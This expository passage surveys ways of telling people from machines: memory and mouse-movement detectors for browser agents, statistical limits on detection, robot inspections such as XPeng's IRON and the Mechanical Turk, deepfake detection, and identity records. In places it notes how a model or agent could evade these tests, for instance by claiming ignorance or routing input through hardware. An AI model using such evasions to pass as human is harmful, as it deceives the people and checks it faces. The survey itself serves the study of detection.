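A machine can also reveal itself by doing better than a person could. Discover's *How To Identify An AI With A Single Question* describes an early set of test questions that included writing down the first 50 digits of pi. A language model can do this at once, but very few people can. However, a model instructed to pass as human can easily evade the test by answering that it doesn't know.

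An artificial agent can fail a task on purpose more easily than it can fail in the way a person does. In *Are they human?*, Schug and Lake (2026) tested working memory, the small store in which people hold information for a few seconds, with a serial recall task. Participants had to repeat a list in order, as in digit span. Schug and Lake analysed the answers with cognitive modelling, which describes mathematically how people perform such a task. They could tell online participants from language models even after instructing the models to imitate the limits of human memory.

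Not every human weakness would help tell people from language models, because the models share some of them. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models several classic memory experiments. After studying "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sewing", people often falsely remember "needle", and so did the models. Like people, the models also had trouble when many facts shared the same person or place. But they handled meaningless material better than people do and, unlike people, did not remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. This last difference may be smaller than it looks, because the models had to recognise items rather than recall them, and people's advantage is usually weaker in recognition.

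A memory test can mistake a person for a machine. Someone who writes the list on paper will recall it perfectly, and a remote examiner can't see the paper. A person with an exceptional memory may also look artificial. Conversely, a machine could in principle pass as human if its programmer used a published mathematical model of human recall to decide which items it should forget.

### Mouse and keyboard

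Some tests need no special task, because a website can record how visitors move the mouse, click, scroll and type as they use the site. In *Proof of Human*, Agrawal and Hardy describe inferring that a user is human from typing patterns and say that similar logic applies to the mouse. Agrawal's *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature* lists the curve of a mouse's path, the pressure of a touch and the speed of scrolling among the traces that human thinking leaves in physical actions.

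Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested a narrower version of this idea. They compared recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, simulated data for ordinary bots, and 1,025 sessions in which Claude used a browser to fill in forms, search, log in and drag objects. Four of the detectors had only two categories, "human" and "bot". Three of these classed 30%, 35% and 39% of the agent's sessions as human, while the fourth classed them all as bots.

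When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and trained detectors on examples of it, the detectors identified every agent session and never classified a human as an agent. They still identified every agent session when the agent's cursor followed recordings of real human movements. Each test set contained only about 154 human sessions, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%.

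The detectors recognized agents by traces of their automation software rather than by signs of thought. Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to alternate between long pauses, while the model decided what to do, and bursts of action. But the detectors still caught every agent after all the features designed to capture that rhythm were removed. Two measures were enough: the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click duration. Both reflect how the software sends commands to the browser, without the stream of small signals that a physical mouse produces.

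The detector would therefore probably miss an agent that sent its input through the computer's operating system, or through hardware that imitates a mouse, since the browser would then receive more ordinary signals. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested only one family of models and one automation tool. They expect the result to extend to tools that control the browser in a similar way, but have not shown it. The detector would presumably also flag a session in which a person used the same tool to click through a form while making all the decisions.

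In one failed experiment, a classifier that used only the straightness of the cursor's path caught 100% of the agents because it had learned to label every session an agent, including all the human ones. Its likelihood ratio was 1, but reporting only the catch rate would have made the test seem perfect.

### People whom these tests catch

Everyone in Choudhary and colleagues' human data solved a visual puzzle with a mouse. A blind person who uses a screen reader, which speaks the contents of a page aloud, normally navigates with the keyboard and may press a button without touching a mouse. Someone with little use of their hands may use a single switch, voice commands or an eye tracker. To a website, some of these sessions look like an automated browser, because there is no mouse movement before a click and no use of a scroll wheel. Choudhary and colleagues found that their result held when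 they removed the typing and scrolling features, but that check doesn't cover people who never use a mouse.

Tests built on psychological tasks raise the same problem. Tremor affects clicking, colour blindness affects the Stroop task, and brain injury, fatigue or medication may change response speed and the pattern of errors. Rmus and colleagues acknowledge that "human-like" in their study means similar to a fairly small group of people recruited through a single site.

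A low overall false alarm rate can hide a very high rate for a minority. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of a site's human visitors rely on assistive software, and that a test flags 90% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 human visitors, it would wrongly flag 180 of the 200 who use assistive software and 49 of the other 9,800. The overall false alarm rate would be only 2.3%, but nearly four in five of those wrongly flagged would be people using assistive software. A developer who tried the test on 97 random human visitors would have about a 14% chance of including no one who uses assistive software.

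People who work with an AI's help are a different problem, because the examiner has to decide what would count as a mistake. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared survey respondents whose answers had raised suspicion of AI use with the rest. The suspected group switched away from the survey page significantly more often, perhaps to consult a chatbot, but the researchers warn that switching is not a reliable sign by itself, since a person might equally be answering a message. The two groups clicked about the same number of times. The suspected respondents took longer, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, though that difference could be due to chance. Either way, the traditional practice of discarding the fastest responses would not have removed them.

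Whether it is right to flag these respondents depends on the purpose of the check. A psychologist who wants people's unaided opinions has good reason to exclude them, but a website that wants to keep out automated accounts does not, because a person read the page and decided to submit the form. Such a website also has no good reason to exclude somebody with a tremor who asks a browser agent to fill in a tax form, since the taxpayer is a person even if the detector is right that software is moving the cursor.

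A site can limit the harm by letting anyone the test flags prove they are human in another way, such as by answering a call to a phone number already on file. By counting how many succeed, the site can also estimate how often the test is wrong about the people its developers left out.

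## Whether a difference in behaviour must always exist

Developers can train a machine to perform tasks more like a person, and each improvement removes some of the clues an examiner relies on. In *Detecting Androids* (1999), Antoni Diller, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, argued that some clues will always remain because human beings cannot design and build an undetectable android. He restated the argument in 2011, together with a method of detection. If the argument is sound, an examiner who finds no difference between an android and a person has missed one.

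### A machine built from a false theory

Designing an android takes theories of human behaviour as well as theories of mechanics. Physics is enough to build a machine that can shake hands, but not one that knows when a handshake is appropriate. Diller considers only behaviour connected with emotion, and supposes for simplicity that the designers use a single theory of it. The argument then runs:

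1. The theory produces the android's emotional behaviour, so the android can never do anything that contradicts the theory.
2. All scientific theories are false, including this one.
3. Some human behaviour therefore contradicts the theory.
4. In the circumstances where a human behaves that way, the android cannot, so an observer can tell them apart.

Suppose the theory is that people tremble before a job interview if they believe that failing to get the job would prove them worthless. An android built on this theory, and holding that belief, trembles before every interview. Sooner or later, a human with the same belief will not tremble. Psychologists would then revise the theory, but the android would go on trembling.

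The android is like an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, and the human being is like the real solar system. Someone could build an orrery on Ptolemy's theory, with the Sun and planets moving around the Earth. Measurements of the real planets refuted Ptolemy, but no measurement of the model could, because it can only move according to his theory.

To test a suspect, an examiner would find out which theory its manufacturer used, identify a human behaviour that contradicts the theory, and put the suspect in a situation where a human would behave that way. If the suspect does too, it is human; otherwise it is an android.

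The claim that all scientific theories are false rests mainly on the failure of past theories such as phlogiston, Ptolemaic astronomy and the indivisible atom. Diller sees no good reason to exempt today's theories, though he grants that this record is strong evidence and not a proof. A reader objected in a letter to *Philosophy Now*, which published the 1999 version, that we can say only that no general theory can be *known* to be true, a claim too weak to support the argument. The objection is fair, but it matters only for the distant future. For now, Diller cites a textbook that discusses about thirty competing theories of emotion, and an android built on any of them would surely go wrong somewhere.

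### Machines that nobody built from a theory

The developers of a language model choose a network design and a training text, but they don't write down a theory of anxiety. The model learns from the text how anxious people talk. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique, Centaur, a model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments, predicts people's individual responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. An examiner using Diller's method on such a system would have no theory to look up.

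The best reply for Diller is that the argument doesn't need a written theory. Any procedure that generates a machine's behaviour approximates human behaviour from a limited sample of what people have done, and it will probably go wrong outside that sample. Centaur went wrong in this way. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report from *Science* (2025).

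This version of the argument is more plausible than the original, but it is a generalisation from experience and no longer a proof. It also does not guarantee that a flaw will stay visible, because an operator can delay the answers and developers can retrain a model on whatever gave it away.

A copy of a particular person's brain would not depend on psychological theories. Its makers would need theories of how nerve cells work, which are presumably also false somewhere. But a small error in those theories would make the copy behave slightly differently from the original person while still behaving like a human being. The difference might be no greater than that between the same person tired and rested, and an examiner who had never met the original would have no way to detect it. Diller's 2011 paper limits its conclusion to machines with mechanical and electronic components, so it also does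 not cover a manufactured being of living tissue.

### When people only sometimes refute the theory

The method of detection is less reliable than it looks, even for the android Diller has in mind. A single human exception can refute a theory about people, but the person being tested may not be an exception. Suppose the android always trembles in this situation, and one anxious human applicant in twenty does not. An agent that sits still is then certainly not this android. But the method also classes an agent that trembles as an android, and 19 out of 20 anxious humans tremble. Trembling has a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 95, or 1.05, so it raises a 50% probability that the agent is an android to only 51%.

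An examiner could combine many such situations. If the theory is wrong about 5% of people in each of 60 situations, and its errors are independent, a human has about a 95% chance of departing from it at least once. If an agent followed the theory all 60 times, the likelihood ratio would be about 22 in favour of its being the android. But the examiner must know the theory to choose the situations, and a manufacturer has a strong incentive to keep it secret. Diller accepts that an examiner may have to repeat the procedure for every theory in use, and that the revealing behaviour will become harder to find as theories improve.

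A designer could also use probabilities instead of strict rules. The android might tremble before 70% of interviews, chosen at random, because the theory gives that as the human rate. If the true rate is 60%, the theory is false, as Diller requires, but neither trembling nor sitting still contradicts it. The android does everything that humans do, only at different rates, so a difference may exist that no single observation would reveal.

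### How far apart two kinds of behaviour are

Statisticians measure this kind of difference by the total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest gap, across all possible events, between an event's probability when the agent is a machine and its probability when the agent is human. TV is 0 if machines and humans behave identically, and 1 if some event always happens with one and never with the other. For the android that trembles 70% of the time instead of 60%, it is 0.1.

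A verdict of "artificial" is an event, so the share of machines that a test catches can exceed the share of humans it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine behaviour. If half the agents are machines, the smallest possible average error is ½(1 − TV), as *Who Wrote This?* explains. With a TV of 0.1, even the best possible detector would be wrong 45% of the time.

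Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the corresponding limit on AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of machines caught against the share of humans flagged as the detector becomes less strict. For a given TV, the best possible curve starts at height TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below it is 1 − ½(1 − TV)², which multiplies out to the formula. A TV of 0.1 gives an AUC of at most 0.595, barely better than guessing. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and a test that catches 90% of machines while flagging 1% of humans requires at least 0.89.

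The limit holds for every detector, including any not yet invented. How serious an obstacle it is depends on how small TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, and support this with two experiments. In one, with artificial three-symbol sequences, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, the estimated distance between human web text and the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell as the model grew. To make that estimate feasible, the researchers replaced the vocabulary with five broad groups of words. Grouping can only hide differences, so the full distance may have been much larger than the estimates.

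There is also a theoretical reason to expect TV to shrink. A language model is first trained to predict human text, which reduces its shortfall from perfect prediction, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. TV can be no larger than √(KL/2). *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes from this that detection will work only until models come close enough to human writing. But the shortfall adds up over a text, so a model that is almost perfect at each word can still be easy to detect over a thousand words. Developers also then train models as assistants, which gives the models habits that most human writers lack.

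An existing detector's accuracy can show that TV is not small. If a detector correctly classifies a fraction *a* of texts when half are by machines, TV must be at least 2*a* − 1. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) uses this relation in discussing student essays. GPTZero correctly classified 77% of the single conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test, so TV was at least 0.54 for that mixture of machines. Poor accuracy would not show that TV is small, because the detector may be missing the difference.

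### Collecting more observations

The limit of 0.595 applies to a single observation, such as one message. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can often combine many observations, for example by using all of a social media account's posts to judge whether a program runs it. They proved that if the two distributions differ at all, enough independent observations will separate them as reliably as one likes. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

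For example, suppose people make a typing slip in 40% of their messages and a machine does so in 30%. In 240 independent messages, a person makes 96 slips on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.6, and the machine makes 72, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the examiner classifies anyone who makes fewer than 84 slips as a machine, the cutoff is about 1.6 standard deviations from each average. About 5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point on one side, so the examiner wrongly flags about 5% of people and misses about 5% of machines.

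| Independent messages | TV between all the human's messages and all the machine's | Smallest average error | Highest AUC the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 45% | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 37% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 15% | 0.96 |
| 240 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.995 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1% | above 0.999 |

If the machine made slips in 35% of its messages, the examiner would need about 950 messages to keep both error rates at 5%. Even 240 messages would fill thirty typical games of the three-party test, in which the median five-minute game had eight. An examiner could collect that many from an account with years of posts, but not from a phone call with a stranger.

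Messages written in one sitting are also not independent, because they share a topic, a mood and a keyboard, so each adds less information than an independent message would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to this case, and the required number of messages rises with the size of the related groups and the correlation within them. By the usual correction from survey statistics, messages in batches of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each batch would raise the 240 to about 670. Pooling also assumes that all the messages come from one source. If a person writes half of an account's posts and a program writes the rest, the combined slip rate describes neither of them.

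Chakraborty and colleagues tested pooling on news and encyclopedia passages, with GPT-2 as the machine. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. This jump is surprisingly large. If the scores followed bell curves, doubling the evidence would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something else may have helped the classifier. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews later found, in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025), that even machine text altered to escape detection also becomes distinguishable from human writing as the number of documents from one source grows.

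*Who Wrote This?* notes that these findings are compatible with the limit on a single observation. A detector can fail on one message but succeed on a thousand. The article also cautions that a longer text does not guarantee an error near zero. Extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but it may add little new information.

An examiner who can ask questions can also look for a situation in which people and machines differ more. If people slipped 40% of the time on some task and the machine only 10%, about 20 attempts would keep the chance of mistaking either for the other near 5%. One attempt at recalling 50 digits might be enough to identify Centaur as a machine, provided nobody had disguised its memory. Diller's method amounts to a search for such situations. His argument makes it likely that they exist for any android designed from psychological theory, but it does not guarantee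 that an examiner will find one in the time available.

### When the person tested is unlike the average

The calculation with 240 messages treats all humans as one source with a slip rate of 40%, but people vary, and the examiner is testing one of them. Garland supposes that 10% of students write so much like an AI that the TV between each of them and the machine is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' own essays, and so at least 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university limits each student's risk of a false alarm to 1%, and even one student is within 0.05 of the machine, the detector can catch at most 6% of the machine's essays. Garland chose these figures for illustration, since nobody has measured how many students write this much like a machine.

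These results concern a single document, but collecting more does not always remove the problem. Suppose one person in ten is careful enough to make typing slips in only 30% of messages, the same rate as the machine. Their slips will not distinguish them from the machine, however many messages the examiner collects. Any rule based on slips that catches 95% of machines will also flag 95% of these people, so at least 9.5% of all people will be falsely flagged. With thousands of messages, the examiner would hardly ever accuse an average typist but would almost always accuse one of these careful typists, and would be more confident in the accusation because of the amount of evidence.

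The examiner can look for other features in which careful typists differ from the machine, or compare the agent's messages with its earlier ones. Garland recommends that universities keep a profile of each student's writing, so that they can compare a new essay with that student's work rather than with people's writing in general. The same comparison could reveal that a program has taken over a person's account. It does not help with an agent that was artificial from the start, because a machine also wrote its earlier messages.

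## Examining the body

An examiner in the same room as an agent can collect evidence that doesn't depend on how it behaves. The examiner can look and listen, then touch the agent or take its temperature, then use an imaging device such as an X-ray machine, and finally open it up. Each step is more intrusive than the last, so it makes sense to follow this order and stop when the answer is clear enough.

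All four steps mainly test composition. They settle the question of history only if the body is entirely machinery, which somebody must have made, and the question of control only if they reveal a person hiding inside.

| Check | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Look and listen | Composition, if the imitation is poor | Costumes, good synthetic skin, added noises |
| Touch and temperature | Composition of the surface | Heated skin, or a person's artificial limb |
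| Imaging | Composition of the part imaged, and whether anyone is inside it | Implants, or a part that nobody imaged |
| Opening up | Composition of the part opened, and whether anyone is inside it | Treating one part as the whole |

Warmth is weak evidence that a body is alive. Motors and batteries give off heat, and *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) mentions mannequin heads that researchers warmed to fool thermal sensors.

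### Cutting open IRON

On 5 November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng showed a humanoid robot called IRON walking across a stage in Guangzhou. It had soft synthetic skin, a female shape and a smooth gait. New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* reports that people in the audience murmured that it was a woman in a suit, and someone online claimed to see her ears through the fabric. The suspicion was reasonable, because Tesla had introduced its Optimus robot in 2021 with a man in a spandex suit.

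The next morning XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a behind-the-scenes video. City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* says it showed features including lattice-like "muscles", mechanical hand joints and microphones in the head. KMJournal describes He unzipping the robot's back to show the parts inside. The video was strong evidence that XPeng had a robot, but it could not prove that the machine on film was the figure that had walked on stage. One reader of New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025) suggested that a woman could be wearing a back plate with lights.

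About 24 hours after the launch, XPeng brought IRON back on stage and cut its leg open with scissors. (Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* places the cut during the launch, but New Atlas and New Mobility News agree on the later time.) PC Gamer's *Xpeng CEO demonstrates the company's latest sashaying robot* describes the team cutting through the skin and artificial muscle until the audience could see metal rods and motors. IRON then walked again. The demonstration ruled out a suit worn by a person with two ordinary legs.

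It did not rule out a person with a prosthetic leg, which Dao Insights reports some sceptics proposed. The idea has a precedent. In the 1900s, theatres in the United States and Europe exhibited Enigmarelle, a supposed automaton that walked, rode a bicycle and wrote its name on a blackboard. It had steel feet, and unbuttoning its waistcoat revealed wheels and wires. The man inside was probably Alba W. Root, a performer who had lost both legs and also worked as a bicycle acrobat on artificial ones.

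XPeng made the mistake of opening a part of the body that a person can live without. Opening the head and chest on stage would have answered the sceptics, because nobody can replace both with machinery. An X-ray of the torso would also have answered them, without damaging anything.

Even so, the cut was strong evidence. Suppose a viewer thought there was a 10% chance that IRON was a person in a suit. XPeng could certainly show a mechanical leg if IRON was a robot, but in a hoax it could show one only if the performer was an amputee or the company had planned for this challenge, which might have a chance of 1 in 50. The likelihood ratio is then 50, and the odds that IRON was a robot rise from 9:1 to 450:1. The 1 in 50 is a guess, but a sceptic would need a much larger figure to keep believing in a hoax.

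Later events also make a hoax less likely. In September 2026 XPENG (2026) announced that it had opened production lines for IRON and planned to deliver robots to the market in 2027, which would let buyers look inside them.

Neither display was evidence of who or what controlled IRON. New Mobility News notes that the demonstrations were tightly choreographed and that no raw footage of IRON offstage had appeared. XPENG, the manufacturer, reports that a finished IRON walked off the production line autonomously, but someone could have steered it by radio.

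### The man in the chess machine

IRON's audience took a machine for a person, but for more than 80 years audiences of the Mechanical Turk took a person for a machine. Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed the Turk at the Austrian court in 1770. It was a life-size figure in Ottoman dress, seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top, and it beat most of its opponents. Johann Maelzel later bought it and took it around Europe and the United States.

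Before a game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors and held a candle behind it so the audience could see through. A chess player was inside the whole time, sitting on a sliding seat. The visible clockwork and the drawer reached only a third of the way back. As the exhibitor opened one door and closed another, the player slid out of view and dummy machinery moved into the space. During the game, magnets under the pieces showed the player which ones had moved, and the player moved the Turk's arm with a linkage.

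The exhibitor showed the audience the parts of the interior one after another, in a chosen order, but the audience believed it had seen the whole interior at once. An inspection is much weaker evidence when the owner decides what to open. XPeng also chose which parts of IRON to open, so the inspection would have been better evidence if a sceptic had chosen them.

On a hot day in Baltimore in 1827, two boys on a nearby roof saw the Turk's player, William Schlumberger, climb out of the cabinet. A local newspaper printed the story, but a more prestigious one dismissed it as a publicity stunt by Maelzel, and the Turk's reputation survived.

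### Poe's reasons

The writer Edgar Allan Poe watched the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in an essay of April 1836 that a man was inside. The essay, reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997), supports this conclusion with seventeen numbered observations. Poe was right that a man was inside, but he wrongly thought the player climbed into the figure and looked out through gauze in its chest.

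Poe's best evidence was about Schlumberger, who travelled with Maelzel and had no visible job except to help pack and unpack. He was never in sight during a game, though people often saw him just before and just after. When he fell ill in Richmond, the exhibitions stopped until he recovered. An ordinary assistant with an even chance of being out of sight during any game would be out of sight for ten in a row only about once in a thousand times, while a hidden player would be out of sight every time.

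The order in which Maelzel opened the doors was also good evidence. He sometimes changed the routine, for example by opening the drawer first, but never in a way that would have exposed a man moving around as Poe described. Poe saw that these small changes strengthened the argument, because habit alone could have explained a routine that never varied.

Poe also described an experiment based on the Turk's shoulder, which stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. If the visitor, who played at a separate table, took back a move after the shoulder had stirred, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had not yet undone the move on the Turk's own board. Poe concluded that somebody inside could see the visitor's table. The test is clever, but its result fits badly with the real mechanism, because the hidden player followed the game by magnets under the Turk's board. Perhaps the hidden player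 heard the visitor announce a mistake, or perhaps Poe misreported the result.

Several of Poe's other reasons were bad. He argued that a machine can calculate because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that only a mind can play chess because no move follows necessarily from another. But a machine can follow fixed steps to choose among moves, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Poe also thought that a true chess machine would win every game, because making one that always won would be no harder in principle than making one that won once. He took the Turk's irregular timing as further evidence of a human player, though a machine may need longer for harder positions. The same reasoning would lead an examiner to conclude that almost any early chess computer had a person inside.

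These bad reasons depend on an assumption about what a machine must be like, and they led to the right answer only because nobody could build a chess-playing machine in 1836. The evidence about Schlumberger would still be good today.

Maelzel never claimed that the Turk was a pure machine. When people asked, he always answered, "I will say nothing about it." Poe reasoned that Maelzel would gladly have said yes if it were true, because the belief sold tickets. The evasion is therefore some evidence of a hidden man, but weaker evidence than Poe thought, since a showman can also profit from a mystery.

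### Robots with a person elsewhere

A person can control a machine from outside it. Mephisto, a chess-playing figure first shown in London in 1878, was operated by a chess master in another room through mechanical and electrical connections. Someone who took it apart would have found only machinery, even though a person was choosing its moves.

Some companies now sell this arrangement openly. The American firm 1X offers a home robot called NEO for $20,000. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can do only very basic tasks by itself, and that for harder chores the owner books a session in which an employee in California controls it remotely. According to the Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* from SMARTmania, rings of light where its ears would be change colour while the employee is connected. The lights are a useful sign that a person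 is in control, but they depend on the manufacturer wanting people to know.

Others have been less open. SMARTmania adds that people remotely controlled some of what Tesla's Optimus robots did at an October 2024 event, where the robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. It also reports that Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay on the hidden labour in robotics, describes demonstrations that looked autonomous because the operators were out of sight behind the stage.

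Watching the robot's movements may not help much either. In November 2026 the Chinese company Unitree showed humanoids that copied an operator's punches, running and somersaults. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) gives the company's own figure for the delay, 80 to 100 milliseconds. People usually need about twice as long to react to something they see, so a bystander would hardly notice it. Untrained viewers performed close to chance in Nakajima's experiment with robot videos. An examiner who wants to know who is in control has to test the robot's connection.

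### Voices and faces at a distance

On a phone or video call, the examiner cannot touch the body, and software may have produced what they see and hear. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues (2025) with voice clones, which are synthetic copies of a particular person's voice. Listeners took a clone for the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. If they were equally accurate on real and synthetic voices, a verdict of "AI" would have a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

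*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many other studies put listeners' accuracy between 60% and 80%, while one found only 16% for recordings that mixed real and synthetic speech. People do better in their native language, and training can help.

People may be worse at telling AI voices from human ones in scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the opening seconds of 16 scam calls, half with AI voices and half with human ones reading the same scripts. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts included the same "uh" and "um" for both kinds of voice. The study used only two synthetic voices and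 two human speakers, so the result may depend heavily on those four. It is still a good reason not to treat hesitation as evidence that a voice is human.

Software does better on video, especially when the examiner makes the caller move. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested live face swaps, in which a program replaces the caller's face with somebody else's. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with swapped ones. While the caller held still, an automatic detector reached an AUC of 0.878. When the caller had to turn, smile or cover part of the face in random order, the AUC rose to 0.988.

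Covering part of the face is a popular challenge, but against one of the two programs the detector did worse with it (0.840) than when the caller held still (0.910), possibly because that program was running a feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face. Callers with swapped faces also took about a second longer to complete a challenge, partly because of processing delays.

The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 swapped sessions and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones, so it was about 9 times as likely to reject a swapped session as a genuine one. If one caller in a hundred uses a swap, a rejected caller has only about an 8% chance of using one. Other methods can also flag genuine callers. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports 82.5% accuracy from tracking where callers look, but warns that the method could wrongly flag people with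 a squint.

A successful detection is also easy to misread. In every face swap that Firc and colleagues tested, a living person's movements drove the picture. The detector found a false face, which matters greatly to a bank, but the caller was human. Similarly, a synthetic voice may belong to someone who has lost the ability to speak and types each sentence.

A robot with a realistic face would cause the opposite problem, because the video would show a real object and contain no editing to detect. Chen and Xu tested six existing deepfake detectors on recordings of a robot face that moves its lips in time with speech. They set each detector to flag 5% of ordinary human faces. Three flagged at least 97% of the robot's video frames, one flagged 47%, and two flagged fewer than 7%. Those two flagged the robot less often than human videos that had gone through the same processing, so a "fake" verdict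 from either was slight evidence that the face was human.

Chen and Xu also tested software that looks for masks and photographs held up to a camera. The best program flagged every frame of the physical robot and 14% of the processed human frames, so it flagged the robot about 7 times as often. But anyone who sees this robot can tell it is a robot. Chen and Xu think the software reacts to faces that don't look human. If so, it will work less well as robot faces come to look more human.

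### A body of living tissue

Every check so far looks for a difference in material, so none of them would expose a replicant. This is presumably why the police in *Blade Runner* use the Voight-Kampff test instead of a scanner. The test measures involuntary reactions to upsetting questions.

A body might still carry traces of its history. Tooth enamel forms in childhood and the body does not renew it, so forensic scientists can estimate a person's year of birth from the enamel's radioactive carbon, which reflects the level in the air when the enamel formed. A being built as an adult four years ago might have teeth that all date from the same recent year, and its bones might lack the marks of growth. But a manufacturer who knew about these tests could choose materials to defeat them, and a being grown from an embryo would pass them anyway. The tests could therefore provide strong evidence that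 a being was manufactured, but only weak evidence that it was born.

The more an agent resembles a person, the harder it is to justify an invasive test. XPeng's staff could safely cut IRON because they already knew it was a robot. The sceptics thought a woman was inside, so if they were right, the test they wanted could have wounded her. An outside examiner, like the sceptics, doesn't know that the figure is a machine. If the examiner is 99% sure that each of 100 figures is a machine and cuts them all, one person on average will be hurt. Thermal cameras and chest X-rays would find nearly all the people among them before any cutting.

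Consent would remove much of the problem, but only if people are free to refuse. Someone may decline a scan or a blood test because of pregnancy, religion, a fear of needles or a wish for privacy, so refusal is poor evidence that someone is artificial. People with artificial limbs would also face disproportionate suspicion.

Finding that an agent is artificial would not justify having cut it open. Before IRON was cut with scissors, He Xiaopeng told the audience that he wanted to apologise to it and hoped this was the last time it had to "prove it is itself", according to PC Gamer. The apology was probably showmanship, since IRON is made of rods and motors. But a replicant has living nerves, and the examiner would have no good reason to think that the cut did not hurt.

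## Checking origin and control

A manufactured being of living tissue could pass every test of its conversation, work and body, because those tests examine only its present state. If its makers recorded making it, an examiner could still learn its origin from their records. Records can also show who is controlling an agent when an inspection may not. Inspecting the chess machine Mephisto, for example, would not have revealed who controlled it, because its operator was in another room.

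Anyone who relies on a record has to accept that its author knew the truth and reported it honestly, that nobody has altered the record since, and that it is about this agent. None of this depends on what the agent says or believes about itself, so a good record works as well for checking an agent that lies as for one that has somebody else's memories. But instead of trusting the agent, the examiner has to trust the honesty and care of the people who wrote and kept the record, whom they have probably never met.

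Trusting a registrar is usually safer than trusting an agent's self-report. A registrar has little to gain from lying about a stranger, and an examiner can compare the register with other records. But a corrupt registrar can deceive everyone who uses the register, about any number of agents, while a lying agent deceives only the people it talks to. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record, but not that the record was true when written.

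| Instrument | Whom the examiner trusts | What a valid record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth record | The registrar and whoever reported the birth | A child was born | Whether this adult is that child |
| Serial number | The manufacturer | The manufacturer built a unit with that number | Whether this is the unit, and who controls it |
| Signed web request | Whoever publishes the key | A holder of the key signed the request | Whether software or a person chose the action |
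| Personhood credential | The issuer | The issuer believed that a person enrolled | Whether that person is acting now |
| Mark in an image or recording | The maker of the tool | A certain tool made or edited the file | Who posted it |

### Birth records and witnesses

A parent or someone who attended a birth reports it to a registrar, who records the child's name, parents and date of birth. An adult who later shows a certified copy may be somebody else, even if the copy is genuine, because a birth certificate normally has nothing on it to match against a face.

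*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes identity documents, such as passports, with a chip that holds a cryptographically signed name, date of birth and face image. An examiner can check the signature and compare the image with the holder's face. But passport offices rely on earlier documents, so someone who gets a false birth certificate accepted can receive a genuine passport. Online checks are weaker. Many US identity cards have no such chip, so websites ask for a photo of the card or a selfie with it. AI tools can fake these selfies, and criminals can buy photos of real people holding up their passports.

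According to Adler and colleagues, around 850 million people have no official identity document. An agent without papers may well be one of them.

Witnesses who knew the person at different ages can connect the infant to the adult, but their independence matters more than their number. Suppose that a relative, a teacher and a neighbour would each vouch for a genuine person 90% of the time and for an impostor 10% of the time. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the person is genuine by 9. If the three are independent, they multiply the odds by 729, which raises a probability of 50% to 99.9%. If the teacher and the neighbour know only what the relative told them, they add no evidence to the relative's, and the probability rises only to 90%. A photograph that the agent itself supplies, like Rachael's, adds no independent witness.

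Some online systems apply the same idea by having trusted members vouch for newcomers, who can later vouch for others. Adler and colleagues consider this a strong way to confirm that a person exists but a poor way to confirm that the person has joined only once, because someone with several separate social circles may find people to vouch for them in each.

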